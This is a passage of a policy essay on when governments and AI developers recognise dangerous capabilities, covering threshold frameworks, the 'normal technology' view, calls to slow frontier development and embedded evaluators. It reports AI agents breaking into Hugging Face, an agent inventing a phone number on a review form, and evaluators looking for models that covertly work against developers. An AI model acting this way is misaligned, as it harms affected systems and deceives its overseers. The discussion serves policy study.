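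Anthropic made such a designation in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These include programs that screen conversations for help with weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the weights. The company could not rule out, as clearly as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version then in force, required the ASL-3 safeguards before the company released or stored a model, unless the model was sufficiently far from the threshold. A model that might be close to the threshold therefore needed them. If the safeguards were not ready, the company could in the meantime use interim measures that brought the risk down to an acceptable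 level.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definite evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In June, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it had already published the steps it was taking to strengthen safeguards and expand testing.

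Both companies had most of the necessary safeguards ready when they made these designations, so acting on a suspicion took fairly little extra effort. The cases show that the procedure can work under those conditions, but neither company had established that the danger was real.

GPT-6 Astra was a harder case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. A model meets the Critical threshold if, for instance, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on internal tests over the previous few days and on expert assessments.

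OpenAI responded to the finding at once by pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extending monitoring to every use of the model with tools, including in training and testing. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra's tasks were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. The company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. It said that both the findings on Astra and the Hugging Face incident had led it to pause some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

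On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further evidence had convinced it that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber activity.

The precautionary designation therefore gained OpenAI 25 days. If it had waited for confirmation, its staff could have kept using Astra during that time under controls meant for a weaker model. But the tests came late. OpenAI was already training Astra and using it internally when it learned how capable the model might be, and it had to build some of the safeguards afterwards. In the formula's terms, OpenAI had removed the delay for confirming the result but still needed time to prepare. This is all based on OpenAI's own account, which doesn't include when Astra first became able to do these things.

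### Tests that depend on noticing a jump

In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google DeepMind said it intended to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might represent an exceptional jump in capability. Under the April 2026 version, the company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for later versions of that model only if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better, and if it believes that this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

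The objection is that the developer has to notice an improvement before it runs the tests meant to detect one. An ability in biology or hacking can grow without much change in a model's general scores, particularly if the general benchmarks are saturated. Google DeepMind partly addresses this by running a quicker check on various versions of a model after each round of further training. The check uses general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size, and may include short forms of the early warning evaluations. Google DeepMind also says it may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if the pace of progress suggests that the buffer has become too small. It helps that the quick checks need few enough resources to run often. The promise to test more often is less reassuring, because it too depends on someone noticing that progress has sped up.

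Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a hypothetical US government AGI project recommends three triggers for technical staff to report to the project's leaders. Staff would report at fixed intervals (such as every quarter), whenever effective compute had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. The fixed dates would catch gradual improvements that nobody had thought significant, and the compute rule would catch a large training run that finished between those dates. She also recommends that staff report a capability well before it reaches the level at which the project must pause. Commercial developers could adopt the same combination, though each full round of tests would take staff time that Anthropic would rather spend on better tests.

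### Thresholds too vague to trigger anything

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The scores involved some judgement and measure only what companies put in writing, so a company may do better in practice. Aviation has also had decades to develop its standards. Even so, a company that adopted the best practices among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the vagueness was avoidable.

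A vaguely worded threshold is easy to keep moving. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists tripwires someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people or pretends to share its developer's aims. The post argues that models have since done everything on the list, or nearly done it, and that companies should now honour the promises they would have made then. Nobody made those promises, and someone writing in 2020 might have chosen other tripwires, but the exercise shows why it helps to commit early. By the time a capability arrives, people have had months to get used to its weaker forms and may no longer find it alarming.

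The developers reply that precise rules go out of date. Anthropic says it found lists of required controls for future models too rigid, and that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. It now prefers that a developer make a strong argument that its models are safe. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks the best remedy would be for outside bodies to judge. Google DeepMind says it can't always anticipate which safeguards a future model will need, so it may choose them when a model reaches the threshold. It also acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the 2026 version an improvement overall but objected that it still relied on the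 company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

The developers' reply has some merit, since a test written in 2023 would probably be too easy for the models of 2026. But this is a better reason to change the tests than to leave the response open. A company can update its biology questions every few months and still commit to a particular level of security if a model answers them as well as an expert. Vagueness also weakens the laws that rely on these documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

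OpenAI had a fairly specific threshold for Astra but had not worked out in advance how it would respond. Its original 2023 framework said the company would develop a model further only if the model's risk, after safeguards, was "high" or lower. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the 2025 revision for not yet specifying the responses to Critical capabilities. When Astra approached that level sixteen months later, OpenAI had to decide on many of the measures while carrying them out, and in August it said it would revise the framework again.

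## The view that there is time to wait for evidence

OpenAI's improvised response to Astra looks less worrying to people who think a new capability takes years to change much outside the company that built it. If they are right, a government that recognises a capability several months late loses little. A rule it writes too early may target the wrong harm and stay in force even so. These people would rather respond to effects they can observe, and use the time until then to gather evidence and strengthen society's defences.

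Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that may become superintelligent.

### From invention to adoption

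Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, which produces a new method or capability, from innovation, which turns it into a product, and diffusion, in which people adopt the product and change how they work. In a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gives language models as an example of invention and a code editor built on them as an example of innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals use such tools to make simple apps.

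Each stage has its own speed limit. Some products have to fail in real conditions before their makers can improve them. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra summarises Narayanan's point with self-driving cars: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Users then need to learn what a product is good for. Organisations and laws may also have to change, which is the least predictable part. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

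This view does not require models to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they found it strange that people warmed to it after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5. They also differ from supporters of capability thresholds. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, summarises one as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

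The historical evidence comes mainly from electricity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, reports that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. But software spreads through the internet almost instantly, and a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike an electric motor, might help organisations overcome the obstacles to using it.

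The two camps also disagree about how fast people are adopting AI itself. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. The guide counters that these were curious early users, that the total had apparently reached only 200 million a year later, and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. It argues for measuring what people do with AI instead. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

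The ChatGPT figure also shows how quickly a barrier can be removed. Most people had ignored the menu for selecting thinking models. GPT-5 made the selection automatic, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say this dramatically increased the models' use. A hospital's liability rules or a bank's old computer systems will take longer to change.

Firms have also been slow to take up AI. The share of US firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would take more than four and a half years to reach 50%. It may take less time, because adoption often speeds up as a technology improves. But a firm that reports using AI may be using it for very little.

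### The evidence dilemma

Narayanan also joined Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and other scientists in writing *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They argued that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster, for instance by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more, and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. A government that adopts their proposal passes some rules early instead of simply waiting, but these are rules that make companies reveal information.

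*International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evidence dilemma in which policymakers can do harm by acting early or by waiting, and the proposal is meant to ease it. People tend to notice one of these mistakes more than the other.

One reason early rules go wrong is that people can forecast a capability correctly and still know little about its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay on what 2026 would look like. The guide calls his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but his predictions about society mostly wrong in direction, as he conceded. Many people had also expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened by 2025, while AI companions and chatbots that feed users' delusions surprised most observers. A legislature acting on the best forecasts of 2021 might have written careful rules on election propaganda without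 addressing AI companions.

The RAND report lists other harms from regulating too soon. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules and start-ups often can't. Restrictions on open models concentrate power in a few laboratories, and restrictions on hacking tools hamper the people who defend computer systems. Some of the damage can't be measured because it consists of research that never began. A dangerous release, by contrast, has identifiable victims and a company to blame, so officials may give it more weight than its probability justifies. A claim that the worst case is catastrophic can also justify almost any amount of precaution.

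In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan offered encryption as a historical warning in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages, so it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The case shows that a government can misjudge a technology badly, but it is weaker evidence that early measures become permanent, because these were reversed.

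Waiting is reasonable only if the evidence will arrive in time to act on it. Insisting on conclusive proof lengthens the recognition lag, which does no harm as long as the lag and the response time together fit inside the window. If proof would take two years and a response one, both fit in a five-year window but not in a two-year one. In the second case a government has to act on weaker evidence, and it would do well to choose measures it can easily undo, as Collingridge advised. The RAND report recommends starting with things worth having regardless of when advanced AI arrives, such as officials who understand the technology and can test it.

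### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, coined the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. The first developer to reach a capability usually spends a great deal on it, then the cost falls and others catch up. Toner wants governments and companies to use this time to prepare for almost anyone having the capability.

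The interval appears to be short. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The imaginary government that takes three months to accept a capability and five more to bring in a rule would need eight months, which is longer than any of these estimates. If it recognised the capability on the first day, it would need five months, and its rule would arrive in time if the gap were seven months but not if it were four.

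Anyone willing to pay can use many closed models on the day of release, without waiting for open models to catch up, so protection against misuse by these users depends on the developer's safeguards. Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to wait either. And an average lag across many tasks could hide one dangerous task on which open models are closer behind.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the same short gap to argue against trying to keep dangerous capilities out of people's hands. Nuclear non-proliferation has needed treaties, inspectors and sometimes military force, and it works as well as it does because bombs require enriched uranium. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so restrictions would delay access by a few months at most and governments would have to keep tightening them. They do not object to voluntary testing before release, which they consider fairly mild and which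 could give defenders time to prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan instead want resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have been better than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited most because they had deeper access to their own systems and used the tools to repair them. They admit that the early internet was less reassuring, since for a while teenagers could bring down leading e-commerce sites.

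*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows what using a buffer might involve. The researchers gave an AI agent the job of building a simple iPhone app and getting it into Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where certain credentials were, and it invented a phone number for Apple's review form. Writing the app cost $25, but the whole run cost about $1,000, almost all of it spent on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

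At that price, spammers could soon submit enormous numbers of apps. The researchers told Apple four weeks before they published, which gave the company best placed to respond a small head start. A single success doesn't show that the agent would usually succeed. This matters less for an early warning, because Kapoor and colleagues want to know what agents can do at their best before everyone's agents can do it. They accept that AI spreads more slowly than it improves, and cite this as a reason institutions need lead time.

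### Existence and spread

The view described so far combines two timescales, the years firms take to adopt AI and the months open models take to catch up with the frontier. Which timescale matters depends on how many people have to use a capability before it has serious effects. The RAND report distinguishes three stages: when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it measurably changes society. It therefore ties security policy to the first stage and labour policy to the last.

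A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen matters as soon as it exists. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million people can use a model and one in a million of them would try to make a biological weapon. That is ten people, and one success would be enough for a catastrophe. Slow adoption by everybody else offers no protection, because these ten do not have to retrain staff, persuade a regulator or change how an organisation works.

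There is still time to act after the model exists. While the model remains inside the company, the people who could misuse it are staff and anyone who breaks in, so the urgent task is to guard the weights. After release, the company has to stop its product from giving the advice. Once an open model catches up, perhaps four months later, the first company's safeguards no longer stop a determined person from getting help, and any remaining protection has to come from the later steps of an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They want better screening of orders for synthetic biology, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to make dangerous compounds with AI to find the gaps.

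All of these measures would also work against attackers who did not use AI, so a government that took them too early would waste little. Waiting for evidence would be hard to defend here. The conclusive evidence would be an attack, and a government that starts improving its screening when a capable model appears may have only months to finish.

Automating office work has a much longer window. If a model could handle insurance claims as well as an experienced clerk, no clerk would lose a job on the day it was created. Someone would first have to build a product around it and connect it to the insurer's records. The insurer would then have to test it, decide who is liable for its mistakes and persuade managers to rely on it. Ten people using the model for claims would make no difference to employment.

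Governments can therefore watch wages and employment and respond to changes, but they will respond too late if they have prepared nothing. Suppose that job losses show up in the statistics three years after the capability appears and become severe after five, and that expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes three years. A government that waits for the statistics will deliver help six years after the capability appears, when losses are already severe. If it passes the legislation beforehand and needs only six months to start the payments, help will arrive after three and a half years. According to the RAND report, too, officials can wait for evidence before they activate a programme, but they have to build it first. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, compares three forecasts of AI's effect on work and argues that the case for starting now does not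 depend on knowing which is right.

The journalist Derek Thompson makes a similar distinction in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), a response to Narayanan and Kapoor. By their account, he accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. They reply that their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. It never relied on slow adoption, because an attacker can skip the process that delays companies.

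This reply creates a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor, because defenders are organisations, which adopt new tools slowly. A criminal group can use a new hacking model on the day it becomes available, while a hospital has to find the money, hire somebody who understands the tool and repair old equipment without interrupting care. The obstacles to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe all apply to that hospital. They say themselves that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that resilience needs many agencies to work together, which the US federal government does badly. Slow adoption gives people more time to adjust to changes in employment, but it also leaves the most vulnerable institutions without new defences for longer.

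### The exception for AI that improves AI

AI systems that can do most of the work of AI research could have large effects even if only one organisation uses them. The first user would be the company that built them, which already has the model, the computers and staff who know how to use both. It doesn't need to wait for customers or regulators, so capabilities could improve quickly inside the company while the Census figures barely change.

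Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help, would not lead to superintelligence. They argued that the obstacles lie outside the AI systems, so a better design can't remove them. In a footnote to the guide, they conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. This exception had become more prominent by July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a speech to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

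That September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its AI research its own models were doing. In response, Narayanan warned against treating delegated tasks as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Many software teams already had AI write nearly all their code, he said, yet they still needed people and shipped only moderately faster. He expects the same elsewhere, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-specify work in between. He considers this human bottleneck good because it keeps people in control.

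METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the bottleneck may already be easing. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for most, "perhaps ≈80%", of the current acceleration in the company's progress. The essay notes that METR relied on private data and Anthropic's own measure of capability. It also cites economists who find that each advance takes more resources than the last, which could prevent a runaway process. Faster progress with AI's help is still some way from AI that improves itself without people.

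*ai is not normal technology*, which criticises the whole framework, argues that AI is not continuous with earlier technologies just because its effects are gradual at first. Electricity also spread gradually, but it could not do research to improve itself. If self-improvement did cause a sudden change in AI, the preceding years of slow adoption would have been a poor guide to how fast that change would be.

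Narayanan is prepared to regulate full recursive self-improvement, which he regards as the point at which people could lose control over AI. He thinks this kind of closed loop is arguably a more important and more practical target for regulation than the amount of computing power a model uses. A rule against closing the loop would have to be in force before any developer had closed it, so on this one question he would not wait to see the effects.

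## The view that development should be slowed

Narayanan wants a rule against AI that improves itself without human involvement. Some heads of AI companies now argue more broadly for slowing all frontier AI development until testing and safeguards catch up. This would allow more time to recognise new capabilities and change course, rather than reduce the delays in doing so.

The case for slowing AI development depends partly on how hard it is to make governments act faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If governments can't act much faster, an alternative is for AI developers to slow down.

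### The open letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies. A few days later, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

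The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter on similar terms, saying that the world might need to slow AI down "at some point in the future". Someone who wanted the option of slowing down but opposed using it in 2026 could therefore sign, so the signatures do not show how many people supported a slowdown that year.

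In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi argues that asking early matters because companies and governments that have not prepared will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower progress straight away. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him, because a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

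When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He wrote that studying the models of that period to learn how to control later ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to make AI systems behave as intended.

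The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government help because of legal obstacles.
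- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised that OpenAI, too, would give evaluators employee-like access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers but would not address Amodei's first concern, because a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing either.

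### What a slower pace would gain

In the earlier example, the best model's time horizon doubled every four months, so it grew fourfold, from 16 hours to 64, in the eight months the government took to respond. If it had doubled every eight months, it would have grown only to 32 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in eight months | Horizon when the rule takes effect | Time until the horizon passes 40 hours |
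|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 times | 64 hours | 5.3 months |
| 6 months | 2.5 times | about 40 hours | 7.9 months |
| 8 months | 2 times | 32 hours | 10.6 months |
| 12 months | 1.6 times | about 25 hours | 15.9 months |

The last column is based on the earlier assumption that the rule's safeguards work only below 40 hours. The eight-month response arrives in time once the doubling time is slightly more than six months. In this example, cutting the pace by about a third would be enough, even if the government and its testers worked no faster.

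The gain also depends on when the slowdown starts. Halving the pace doubles the remaining time, so it gains a year only if the dangerous capability was a year away at the original pace. If the critical level is the botnet that Amodei feared within 6 to 12 months, halving the pace in September would have gained 6 to 12 months. To gain one to two years, developers would have had to cut the pace to a third, turning 6 months into 18 and 12 into 36.

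Slowing development to half speed is also less drastic than it sounds. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Halving that pace would only restore the earlier one.

### The fear of losing to rivals

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the main commercial obstacle in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company might prefer that all of them slow down rather than all race, yet each does better by racing whatever the others do. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said on 30 November that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether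 its rivals followed comparable standards.

Governments have the same worry about each other. US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Amodei wants to hold China back by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to it, and by better protecting American models from theft and copying. He argues that a larger lead lets American companies slow down without being overtaken. But these measures give China a reason to refuse the global agreement he wants, so his plan is more convincing as a way for democracies to slow down alone than as a basis for a treaty. Even then, the lead might shrink during the slowdown, as in Gan's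 example of a pause.

Some critics doubt AI companies' motives for warning about AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that when Anthropic gave that warning in June, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic has since raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, and it could benefit from looking responsible and from rules that also restrain its competitors. These interests are a reason to check its claims, but slowing development could still be good policy.

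Others think Amodei asks for too little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei never explains why he believes the last point. Amodei should also say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would, he and the people who want to stop disagree mainly about whether China and others would comply. If he wouldn't, they disagree about how dangerous AI is, which no inspection system could settle.

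### Checking from inside

A company that slows down needs some assurance that its rivals have done the same, and Amodei's main proposal for providing it is embedded evaluators. Anthropic had already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator working inside a company could check what it had left out, and could presumably also tell whether a training run the company claimed to have postponed had begun.

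By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic could not veto their findings, but it could require narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators had less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

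Amodei models this on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. Even a team of the right size would need to be independent. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing against such commercial ties.

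thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms of the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo Research has four months to look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is spending six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests and can't publish results about internal models. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

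These are useful projects, but they fall short of what Altman promised in September. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, the company limits whom they may talk to, and none of them has the job of checking whether it keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the arrangement a retreat from the pledge. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information.

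OpenAI also plans to help outsiders follow its pace by publishing its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well they predict text. It suggests using perplexity with other tests to set limits on progress. If every company published comparable figures, a sudden acceleration would be harder to hide. Perplexity alone would be a poor measure of progress, though, because further training can make a model better at skills such as hacking without making it much better at predicting text.

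### Whether anyone had slowed by December

The clearest case is Anthropic, which delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident forced the delay and that the company will extend it if its security and alignment work is not ready. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow.

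Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is much less substantial for a government. If the whole frontier had stopped for six weeks in the earlier example, the best model's horizon would have been about 50 hours when the rule took effect, instead of 64, which is still above 40. Anthropic also did not stop completely. Its smaller research projects continued and, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), will make up some of the lost time.

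The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI went on releasing frontier models after their promises in September. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Anthropic had changed its schedule, but it was too early to tell whether capabilities were growing more slowly anywhere.

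A rule that applied to every new model could have more effect than a single delay. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve future models. Amodei wants a US law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Suppose a company produces a new generation every four months, each generation doubles the time horizon, and work on the next can't start until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would lengthen the doubling time to about four and a half months, and Amodei's would lengthen it to six or seven, which is about what the eight-month response requires. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

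Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the rest of his proposal. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, accept outside tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. Regulators could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. This would make Karnofsky's if-then commitments legally binding and resolve the prisoner's dilemma within the United States, since no American company could gain by ignoring the rules.

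No such law existed when he proposed it. In September the White House had presented a voluntary accord encouraging companies to work with outside auditors, and had agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure requires a company to slow down. Democrats, some of whom want new restrictions on AI, take control of Congress in January 2027. Anthropic plans to start training its next model that same month. The 6 to 12 months Amodei gave in September end between March and September 2027, so the new Congress would have roughly two to eight months to pass his law and bring it into force.

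## Whether a capability can be foreseen before it appears

If Congress has two to eight months to pass a law, it would benefit from hearing about a dangerous capability before any model has it. Whether researchers can give such a warning depends partly on how abilities appear, and some seem to appear suddenly.

### Why some abilities seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did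 much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted no improvement in the larger ones.

Experts can also misjudge why performance on a task has not improved as models grow. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, still scored no better than chance on a test of what words mean in context. Its developers thought the model's design or training method might be the cause, and suggested training a different type of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and no such redesign.

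In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates these jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many tests give a mark only if every token in the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of *L* tokens right with probability *p*^*L*. For an answer of 30 tokens:

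| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right | Answers with all 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 27 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

Between the second row and the last, the model gets fewer than three more tokens right per answer, but its score rises from 4% to 74%. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time gets a whole answer right only about once in 800 tries, so it has an 88% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

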